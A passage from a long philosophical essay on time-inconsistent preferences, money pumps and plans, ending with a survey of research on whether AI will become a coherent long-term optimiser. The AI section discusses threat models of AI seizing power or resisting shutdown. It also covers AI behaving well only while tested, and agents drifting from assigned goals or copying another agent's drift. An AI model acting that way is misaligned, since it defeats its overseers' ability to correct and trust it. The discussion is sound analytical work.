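3. A rational person predicts their own later choices and takes them into account, at least at points they can reach without having chosen irrationally.
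4. Someone could really face the waiter's three offers.
5. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
6. If certain preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

The first four premises imply that the man pays. The fifth makes paying irrational, and the sixth attributes that irrationality to his preferences. Because of the sixth premise, pointing out that such waiters are rare doesn't answer the argument. Gustafsson claims only that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet, not that circular preferences are expensive in practice.

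The weak point is how to describe the outcomes. The man could say that "onion, a cent poorer, when I could have had it for free" is a different outcome from "onion, a cent poorer", and that he prefers pineapple to it. He would then refuse the first offer. As with Bob's logbook, descriptions this fine can make any behaviour consistent. Gustafsson therefore adds a rule that two outcomes count as the same if it would be irrational to care about the difference. That seems sensible, but it requires a view about what people may rationally care about, which doesn't follow from consistency alone. Someone who thinks that people may care about anything can reject the argument here.

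### Exploiting someone who changes plans

The man's preferences stay the same throughout, as Gustafsson requires in every case. Nora's problem was that her preferences changed between the 1st and the 27th. *Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed, 2018) shows how to exploit someone whose preferences change like this.

Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she counts a unit on Thursday as worth 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday. By Tuesday, with Wednesday only a day away, she counts it as worth 0.2. On Monday, somebody offers her 30 extra units on Thursday for 20 of her units on Wednesday. The 30 are worth 24 Wednesday units to her, so she accepts and now expects 40 and 90. On Tuesday, she gets a chance to give up 40 units on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday. The 40 are now worth only 8 Wednesday units to her, so she accepts again. She ends up with 50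 units on each day instead of the 60 she started with.

Ahmed adds that foresight wouldn't help her, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose Alice knows on Monday that Tuesday's offer is coming and that she will accept it. If she refuses Monday's offer, she will get 70 and 20, which on Monday is worth 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86. If she accepts, she will get 50 and 50, which is worth 90, so she accepts. She would be better off refusing both offers, but she can't rely on herself to refuse on Tuesday. Foresight would help her only if Tuesday's offer depended on her accepting Monday's, because she could then refuse on Monday and keep her 60 and 60.

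Alice's preferences are unrealistically extreme, as Ahmed says, but milder ones lead to the same kind of loss. Suppose the Nora whose β is 0.7 expects 60 points of pleasure on Saturday and 60 on Sunday. On Friday both days are in the future and count equally, so she gives up 20 points on Saturday for 21 on Sunday. On Saturday she gives up 25 points on Sunday, which are now worth only 17.5 to her, for 18 right away. She ends up with 58 points on Saturday and 56 on Sunday, which is less on both days than if she had made neither trade.

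Ahmed calls such preferences inefficient, but says only that this is a reason to call them irrational. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, is more sceptical. When the economist Paul Samuelson set out the exponential model in 1937, he called many of its assumptions arbitrary and denied that it had anything to do with welfare. The model became a standard of rationality largely because of Strotz's proof and the worry that somebody could exploit people whose choices reverse. Callender thinks that discounting at an uneven rate is often rational, and suggests treating distance in time more like distance in space, where few people would expect a sensible person's concern to fall by a fixed proportion per mile.

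### Simply sticking to the plan

The man with the pizza could decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and then refuse them. He would keep his onion pizza and his cent. Philosophers call someone who does this a resolute chooser.

Gustafsson considers the waiter's third offer, when the man still prefers mushroom to onion. If the man refuses, he chooses against his own preference, which is supposed to take into account everything he cares about. Perhaps making the plan changed his preferences, so that he now likes onion best. But then he has escaped by giving up his circular preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show he should do. Or perhaps making the plan left him unable to accept. In that case he had a way of binding himself that wasn't among the choices in the original problem, and a cleverer waiter could make it too expensive to be worth using.

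He might also have come to care about sticking to plans for its own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because having decided something earlier is not in itself a reason to do it now. This reply is convincing in the man's case. He preferred mushroom to onion when he made the plan and still does, so sticking to it only gets him a pizza he likes less. But many people want to be someone who keeps resolutions, much as Bob wants to be honest with lenders, and as a general rule the reply would prohibit that preference. Gustafsson admits that ruling out such preferences goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice.

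*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), an earlier paper, takes a position in between. It accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require people to be resolute, because it applies to each action on its own rather than to a whole course of action. It also questions whether being open to exploitation necessarily proves irrationality.

### Why plans might have authority

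The philosopher Michael Bratman defends plans as useful to people who have limited time and attention and need to coordinate with each other and with their future selves. Such people settle some questions early and leave the details for later. If Nora has decided to save this month, she can tell her friends not to book her a room and can look for something cheap to do instead. She would lose most of these advantages if she reopened the question whenever something pleasant came up. Her reason to stick to the plan is therefore the value of being someone who usually keeps her plans, rather than the old decision itself.

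Bratman thinks that only some plans bind, and one of his tests is whether the person will later be glad to have stuck to the plan. On the 28th, Nora prefers the weekend away, but a month later it would have no special appeal for her, and she would probably be glad to have saved. The man with the onion pizza would never be glad to have kept it, since he prefers mushroom before, during and after the offers. Bratman's test therefore supports sticking to a plan in Nora's case, where preferences change, but it gives the man no way out of the money pump.

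The test works less well for the other Nora, who, like Quinn's man, always thinks that one more trip would do no harm. If she allows herself five trips a year and refuses a sixth, she may look back and think the sixth would have been fine. Yet without some limit she ends up with fifty. Andreou discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's suggestion that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. That seems to describe this Nora well, because no single weekend was a mistake. Gustafsson rejects this, asking how a rule that no single choice breaks could guide anyone who has to choose at particular moments.

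### Rationality at one moment

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, takes the opposite view to Bratman's. Hedden claims that the attitudes a person ought to have now never depend directly on the attitudes that person has at other times, and that in deciding what to think, people should treat their own past and future opinions no differently from other people's.

Hedden's example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics between breakfast and lunch, and again before tea, without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, yet a dozen physicists at a conference may hold a dozen different views and nobody thinks any of them irrational. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists presumably have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day and ought to draw the same conclusion from it. On this account, the difference doesn't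 show that people must agree with themselves over time in a way that they needn't agree with others.

One argument for this view comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is her. But Hedden points out that we can work out what the Los Angeles copy ought to believe from her present evidence, without settling that question. So the rules of rationality shouldn't depend on whether someone is the same person as an earlier one.

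That paper is about belief, and the view is more permissive about wants. Given his evidence, Frank should hold his opinion steady, but no evidence determines how much Nora should want a weekend away. If she wants it more on the 27th than on the 1st, that may be no worse than disagreeing with another person.

*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden, 2013) discusses action and money pumps. One example adapts a story by Derek Parfit. A 20-year-old Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist who knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and he knows that at 60 he will give the other $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to make that age's gift, whether or not he makes the other. But the two gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would prefer making neither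 to making both.

The nobleman loses his money as predictably as the man loses his cent, yet philosophers have been reluctant to call changing one's politics irrational. Hedden thinks they should be equally reluctant in the other cases. He argues that a person's options at any moment are only the decisions they can make then. At 20, the nobleman can't decide what he will do at 60, so making neither gift was never one of his options, and he did nothing wrong by failing to choose it. Hedden compares him to two prisoners who each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but who both end up worse off than if they had both kept quiet. Neither prisoner need be irrational. Hedden does allow that a person might be irrational for lacking the ability to bind their later self.

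Gustafsson answers that the prisoners get into trouble because they want different things, whereas the man with the pizza wants the same things at every offer. He should be able to cooperate with himself, and only his circular preferences prevent it. This is a good answer for the man, but it doesn't cover the nobleman, Alice or Nora, who do want different things at different times. The money-pump argument is therefore much stronger against circular preferences than against plans that reverse, and most of the experimental evidence about people's distant goals concerns reversals.

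Hedden's critics say that pursuing anything takes time. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of a bachelor's degree, which a student can't finish without choosing a subject and staying with it. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one requirement of rationality spans time, the requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. *A Reply to the Synchronist* argues that some requirements apply to processes, such as a train of thought, and that Hedden's arguments do not refute these. Hedden has replied that any such requirements would derive from more basic ones about single moments.

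*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* opens with a simpler problem: someone trades a banana for an apple, then trades back and comes out worse. This seems irrational, but it's hard to say when the person broke a rule. A defender of Hedden has to say either that the trader broke some hidden rule or that the behaviour is only unfortunate.

### Parfit's present aims

Parfit reached a similar conclusion by comparing theories of what people have reason to do. According to the self-interest theory, a person has most reason to do whatever would make their whole life go best, while according to the present-aim theory, they have most reason to do whatever best serves their current aims. Parfit argued that the self-interest theory is unstable because it treats persons and times differently. Under that theory, Nora can ask why she should give up a weekend for a stranger, who isn't her, but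 not why she should give one up for herself at fifty, who isn't here yet.

In the version of the present-aim theory that Parfit took most seriously, some aims are irrational in themselves. His best-known example is a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on any future Tuesday. If he chooses agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday, he is irrational even if his aims are consistent.

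Parfit also thought it could be rational to care less about one's further future, for a reason that has nothing to do with impatience. Over time, people lose memories, beliefs and traits, so Nora has less in common with herself in thirty years than with herself next week. Ahmed argues that this reason leads straight back to exploitation. Suppose that half of Alice's concern for her future self depends on memories, of which she loses 50% a day, and half on character traits, of which she loses 20% a day. (These rates are absurdly fast, to keep the sums short.) Her concern for herself after one, two and three days is then

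½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.65

½ × 0.5² + ½ × 0.8² = 0.445

½ × 0.5³ + ½ × 0.8³ = 0.3185

So the second day of waiting leaves 0.445/0.65, or 68%, of the previous day's value, and the third leaves 72%. The loss slows because the fragile memories fade first, leaving mostly durable traits. Unlike someone facing Sozou's unknown dangers, Alice can't avoid reversals by learning from what happens. By tomorrow she will have fresh memories that fade as fast as today's, so she will be just as impatient about the following day as she is now about tomorrow.

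This is a problem for anyone who wants to use Parfit's reason to justify steady, efficient discounting. It is less of a problem for someone who accepts the present-aim theory, because that theory doesn't imply that a person who follows it every day will do well over a week. Ahmed and such a person disagree about whether doing well over the week is what matters.

### When a borrowed belief about means is wrong

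Suppose Nora goes away every month only because her friends have convinced her that it will help her career, but it doesn't. Gustafsson, Bratman, Hedden and Parfit could all agree that she is making a mistake by her own standards. They don't need to compare what she wants on different days, because on each day the trips fail to get her what she wants. This is the kind of error Wentworth had in mind.

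It need not be irrational, though. Someone who drinks a glass of petrol, with good reason to think it is gin, makes a terrible mistake but may have reasoned perfectly well. Nora may likewise have had good reason to trust her friends. She becomes irrational if her own records show that the trips don't help and she still believes they do. Her habit of trusting people may also be sound even when it gives her a false belief. Like the Tukanoan mother, she can't test everything she learns, and the many good beliefs she gets from others may outweigh a few useless ones.

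### When the pleasure is worth it

The Nora who gets 8 points of pleasure from a weekend away is not making a mistake. She prefers to go whenever she does the calculation, so nobody can exploit her the way they could exploit Alice, and she hasn't broken any plan.

Philosophers who think that a benefit's date should never matter would dispute this for some coherent spenders, but not for the Nora with the 8-point weekend, who doesn't discount at all and still prefers to go. Greene's *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* defends zero discounting as the standard of rationality. The consistently impatient Nora, whose δ is 0.8, chooses a 5-point weekend only because the house is a year away. Without discounting, saving wins by 10 points to 9, so by Greene's standard she chooses wrongly, even though she never changes her mind.

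Her numbers could be wrong. If she has overestimated how much she will enjoy the weekend, as people often do when they predict their feelings, she has made a mistake about the facts.

### When nearness changes the answer

When Nora's β is 0.7, she prefers saving if asked in advance but prefers the weekend when the day comes. Both judgments are hers, and somebody has to say which one should prevail.

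The exploitation argument doesn't settle this. Alice would have avoided her loss by being as patient on Tuesday as on Monday, or as impatient on Monday as on Tuesday. In the second case, she would have refused Monday's offer, accepted Tuesday's, and ended up with 70 and 20, so she would not have been worse off on both days than when she began.

Whether Nora should keep to her plan may depend on what she has learned since she made it. The women who changed their minds about anaesthesia during labour had learned what the pain was like, which was a reason to listen to them. If Nora finds on the 27th that she is far more exhausted than she expected, she too may be the better judge on that day. But if only the date has changed, she knows nothing on the 27th that she didn't know on the 1st. She would rather save for most of the month, and it is hard to see why her preference on one day should outweigh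 her preference on the others. In that case she seems to have more reason to keep to the plan, and Bratman's test gives the same result.

Hedden and a defender of the present-aim theory can still hold that it may be rational for Nora to set up an automatic transfer on the 1st and equally rational for her to cancel it on the 27th. This sounds useless as advice, but they can reply that people always receive advice on a particular day, and on the 27th Nora wants to go away.

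### When the end itself came from others

Finally, suppose that Nora wants a house for its own sake, and wants it because her parents and friends do. Her preferences can still be consistent, in which case no money pump works against her. For Hedden, the origin of this want makes no difference in itself, since only her present state of mind counts. The present-aim theory likewise starts from what she wants now. But most people feel that some origins are worse than others, and that wanting a house because an estate agent lied is worse than wanting one after a happy childhood in a house.

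If the agent told her that landlords would soon stop letting flats, her desire to own a home may rest on that false belief. It should then fade when she learns the truth, because she was only wrong about how to get what she wanted. Her desire is harder to assess if nobody lied and she simply heard people praise home owners for twenty years.

We can't reliably judge Nora's desire for the house by asking whether she would still want it if she knew exactly how she came to want it. Someone thoroughly indoctrinated would pass this test because they would approve of how they were taught. If Byrnes is right that people judge their own desires mostly by what others would approve of, Nora's friends may have given her both the desire and her approval of it. A harmless desire can also fail the test. A violinist might stop loving the instrument on hearing that her parents chose it to impress the neighbours.

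One could ask instead whether Nora's friends would have praised houses just as warmly if owning one were bad for her. If so, their praise is no evidence that a house will suit her, and she has good reason to doubt any belief based on it. But if she wants a house for its own sake, she isn't relying on evidence that it will do anything for her. She then has something to doubt only if final ends can be mistaken. Someone who agrees with Parfit that it is irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays will say that they can, and that Nora has some reason to reconsider hers.

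## Whether advanced AI should be expected to be a coherent long-term optimiser

Those who expect capable AI to be coherent usually point to training, which repeatedly adjusts a system until it scores better, and to competition between systems. They also have to explain why humans are very capable but only partly coherent.

### Training away bad trades

*Agency and Coherence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, on how training might make an AI coherent. Suppose a system trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall. If its score depends on apples, training will weaken the habits that led to those trades. Yudkowsky thinks many small corrections like this add up to something close to maximising a utility function, even if no part of the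 system checks whether the whole is coherent. The Bellman equation works similarly, since if all the neighbouring entries in a table agree, the whole table is coherent.

Grace gives the example of an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evenings only. The user now pays $6 for a membership that offers less than the original $5 one. Such waste could disappear if the program noticed the problem and changed its own preferences, if its developer changed them, or if the user switched to a rival program.

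Grace expects these repairs to leave an agent's aims roughly where they were. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and won't suddenly acquire an unrelated goal. It will waste less, so it will pursue red balls more effectively. But Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, though engineers have sometimes achieved quickly what took evolution that long.

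Coherence can also slow an agent down, as a reader of *Agency and Coherence* pointed out. Suppose one agent never makes an incoherent move and takes 1 second per step, while another has a 1% chance of making one at each step but takes only 0.99 seconds. If a single incoherent move loses the race, the faster agent wins whenever it makes none. Its chance of winning is 50.5% over 68 steps and just under 50% over 69. So coherence helps on long tasks but not necessarily on short ones, at least until rivals start exploiting mistakes, and most AI systems train without such rivals.

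According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), some developers now train models to behave consistently when prompts differ only in some irrelevant detail.

None of this gives a system goals for the distant future. It could stop losing apples during the week and still have no goals for anything after that.

### Capable without a single goal

DragonGod argues in *Contra “Strong Coherence”* that capable agents don't usually have one fixed goal. DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if it always picks the action that does best by a single, unchanging utility function over states of the world. No known animal fits this description. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, but it produced creatures that value play, friendship and love for their own sake, and value them more in some situations than in others. DragonGod expects, with low confidence,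 that machine learning will produce similar agents.

People show that an agent can be very capable without strong coherence, which leaves open whether engineers could build a strongly coherent system and whether anyone will want to. DragonGod argued in the comments that nobody knows how to design such a system for the real world, and that developers can only search for systems that perform well, a kind of search that doesn't produce utility maximisers. One commenter replied that someone could always wrap a mind in a loop that evaluates plans by a fixed goal, but thought this inefficient and, for most goals, a very bad idea.

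DragonGod also asked whether the critics would take a pill that made them maximise one simple utility function. Most people would presumably refuse, because they would lose much of what they care about. An AI with many ends might refuse for the same reason, but that wouldn't stop it, or us, from building a different system with only one end.

Another commenter took a middle position, that an agent's aims may gradually stop interfering with each other without merging into one. Such an agent would no longer lose apples, but it might still want friendship today as well as a result in ten years. This seems the more likely outcome of ordinary training, since a developer who penalises an agent for waste has no particular reason to penalise it for having several aims.

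Long projects need some coordination, because a system that keeps undoing its own work will never finish. But that coordination can come from written plans, tests and supervision. A firm can complete a bridge even if its engineers want different things and some of them leave halfway through.

### What machines might share with people

What we can infer about advanced AI from human incoherence depends on why people are incoherent. If they mostly make mistakes in calculation, more capable machines should make fewer of them.

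If people's incoherence comes mostly from borrowed values, machines may have the same problem. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, including plenty of bad advice. It could pick up the idea that rent is wasted money much as Nora did, without checking it. Later training could correct some of this. Bad programming habits should be easy to remove because a crash reveals a mistake within seconds. Advice about housing takes decades to test, so a model may stay as wrong about it as its sources. The remaining errors would then be concentrated in the long-term decisions that matter for this forecast.

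Present feeling is different because a machine has no hunger or labour pains to change its preferences. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, usually discounts future rewards at a constant rate, and this kind of discounting never reverses a plan. A language model could still imitate human impatience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes how to test for this by offering a model a choice between smaller rewards sooner and larger ones later, and notes that a model's choices may not follow a human discount curve.

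In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes argues that an agent built by reinforcement learning will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the code, and that nobody yet knows how to do so. Byrnes thinks secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule wouldn't be enough, because the robot would learn to want people to notice it following rules and would feel no pride in following them unobserved. Byrnes expects powerful agents that lack something like pride or shame to pursue their goals ruthlessly and to treat people like any other mechanism in their surroundings.

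Byrnes is less definite about language models. They imitate people, so they behave to some extent as if they cared about approval. Researchers disagree about whether this will last as the models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't expect language models to develop into AI with fully human-level abilities, and partly for that reason takes no side.

The argument about reinforcement learning doesn't show that an AI without Approval Reward would pursue long-term goals. In Byrnes's account, the 18-year-old takes a chemistry class because approval makes the first step of a 15-year plan attractive today. An agent without that reward might ruthlessly pursue what it wants in the next hour and never start a 15-year plan. Byrnes assumes that powerful AI will have preferences about the far future and act on them directly. That may be right, especially if developers pay for systems that can do this.

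### Motives that apply to actions

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, questions whether safe AI needs good long-term goals. He was replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will give AI strange and fatal motives. Carlsmith accepts that if a system optimised the world extremely hard for a slightly wrong goal, the result could be nearly worthless to us. But he suggests developers could instead aim for a system that follows instructions and won't seize power or resist being switched off.

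Such refusals are preferences about conduct, like Bob's refusal to cheat his lender. Carlsmith thinks they leave more room for error. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though specially altered pictures fool it in ways that would never fool a person. Similarly, an AI's reasons for refusing to seize power could be quite unlike ours, as long as it refuses whenever it has the chance to seize it. Carlsmith adds that even an AI with perfect long-term goals would probably take over the world to achieve them.

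Carlsmith concedes that the plan has weaknesses. An AI that also has some long-term goal may look for the nearest route its scruples don't block, much as Bob might refuse to cheat the lender himself but hire someone else to do it. It might behave well only while developers are testing it, or apply its scruples oddly in a new situation. Carlsmith calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives in AI smarter than people, and hopes to do so only briefly, if at all.

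This argument about what developers could build gives some reason to think that useful AI needn't be a long-term optimiser. But customers will also want systems that run projects for months, and those systems will need to choose actions at least partly for their effect on how the projects turn out.

### Erratic mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI systems go wrong by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into bias, which is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average. Their measure, "error-incoherence", is

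variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. One whose mistakes are all scatter around the right answer scores 1.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from scatter. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less erratic than those of smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be more erratic on the hardest questions, though this latter trend was noisy.

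Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, objected to the measure. On multiple-choice questions, it is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the questions | Same wrong answer every time | Right every time |
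| The other five | Right 8 times out of 10 | Right 9 times out of 10 |
| Answers that differ from the usual one | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 5 |
| Error-incoherence | 17% | 100% |

The larger model changes its answer half as often but gets the worst possible score, because every mistake it still makes is erratic. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know what the remaining mistakes look like, and the score measures that correctly. But it doesn't show that larger models are less coherent. Graham and colleagues applied four simpler measures of inconsistency to the hardest general-knowledge questions, and all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

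The finding about long reasoning is harder to explain away like this. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest. Lower accuracy should tend to lower the score, but the score rose.

Graham and colleagues also ran their own test on 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, to which a sensible agent should have a settled answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, and each took a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions. This is a lenient test, and developers have probably trained their models to answer many such questions consistently.

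Further training sometimes made a model much less coherent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged the equivalent of about 2.4 positions, and when asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Training removes the contradictions that lower a model's score, but it can evidently create others that don't affect the score.

### Preferences and beliefs

Contradicting oneself is different from having circular preferences, which money pumps exploit. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of outcomes and found circular preferences less than 1% of the time in the largest models they tested. They concluded that models develop coherent preferences as they get larger.

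In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test. They took 100 of these outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers an outcome to a holiday, for example, should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the holiday. A set of seven versions passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

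| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Larger models didn't reliably do better, since the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did best of the three. Reasoning before answering helped all three GPT-5.4 models but made GLM-4.5 do worse. The test is strict because a single small dip fails the whole set, but it would still pass a model that ignored the improvements altogether. Opus 4.6's choices changed little from one version to the next, which may explain part of its high score.

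The failure rate varied by subject. With reasoning, models passed 89% of the time on outcomes about life and species but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 56% to 90% on life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the text they learned from. The borrowed-values explanation predicts this pattern, but it remains a guess because the researchers didn't measure how much disagreement the training text contains on each subject.

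A model's reported preferences may also have little to do with what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found that these preferences did not predict models' behaviour on real tasks.

The newest results concern beliefs. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event, and separately for the probabilities needed to calculate it. For example, the chance that a claim is true might depend on whether its source is careful. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer differed from the calculated one by 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5 were significantly less consistent, and DeepSeek V4-Pro and Grok 4.7 fell in between. Models that reasoned longer weren't more consistent.

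So some models from the second half of 2026 have quite coherent beliefs, at least on problems like these, but this is little evidence about whether their goals are coherent. Potash's test was inspired by a plan from the research organisation LawZero to build an AI that predicts accurately without pursuing any goals.

### Keeping a goal

A long-term optimiser must also keep to its goals over time. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested whether six models could keep to commitments about the plot while playing out interactive stories based on 100 films. After 20 turns, only 42% of stories by GPT-5.2, the most consistent model, were still free of contradictions. For Kimi-K2.5, Grok-4.1-Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, the share fell to near zero as the stories went on. A model that is consistent on most turns can still do badly on this test, because a 4% risk of contradiction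 per turn would leave only about 44% of stories intact after 20 turns.

Failures don't always build up so steadily. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of useless behaviour, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to the model running out of memory.

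Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether agents keep the goal they are given. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini run a simulated investment fund and told them to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Messages from staff and investors then pressed for the opposite. An agent that put 80% of its money into suitable shares without this pressure and 60% with it would have a drift score of 0.2. With a plain instruction to maximise profits, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more forceful instruction reduced drift considerably, and the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments).

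In another version, the agents had to pursue one goal temporarily as a means to the other and then switch. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted. Arike and colleagues found evidence that the agents were partly just continuing the pattern of their earlier actions. That is closer to habit than to a means turning into an end, as when Nora comes to love the weekends she first took to please her friends.

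Newer models did much better at first. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure in GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. But when these models took over a run partway through, after GPT-4o mini had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Across the trading experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift.

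The models that kept drifting had copied another agent's behaviour, even though it didn't serve their assigned goal. Wentworth thinks something similar happens to people. Some of the models may have misunderstood the task, though, since clearer instructions helped GPT-5-mini a lot.

Even GPT-5.1 only kept a goal that somebody had assigned to it, in a simulation of a few dozen rounds. It may have had no preference of its own about the fund's distant future. Menon and colleagues point out that resistance to drift also brings risks, because agents with it would be better at pursuing a harmful goal for a long time and might be harder to correct.
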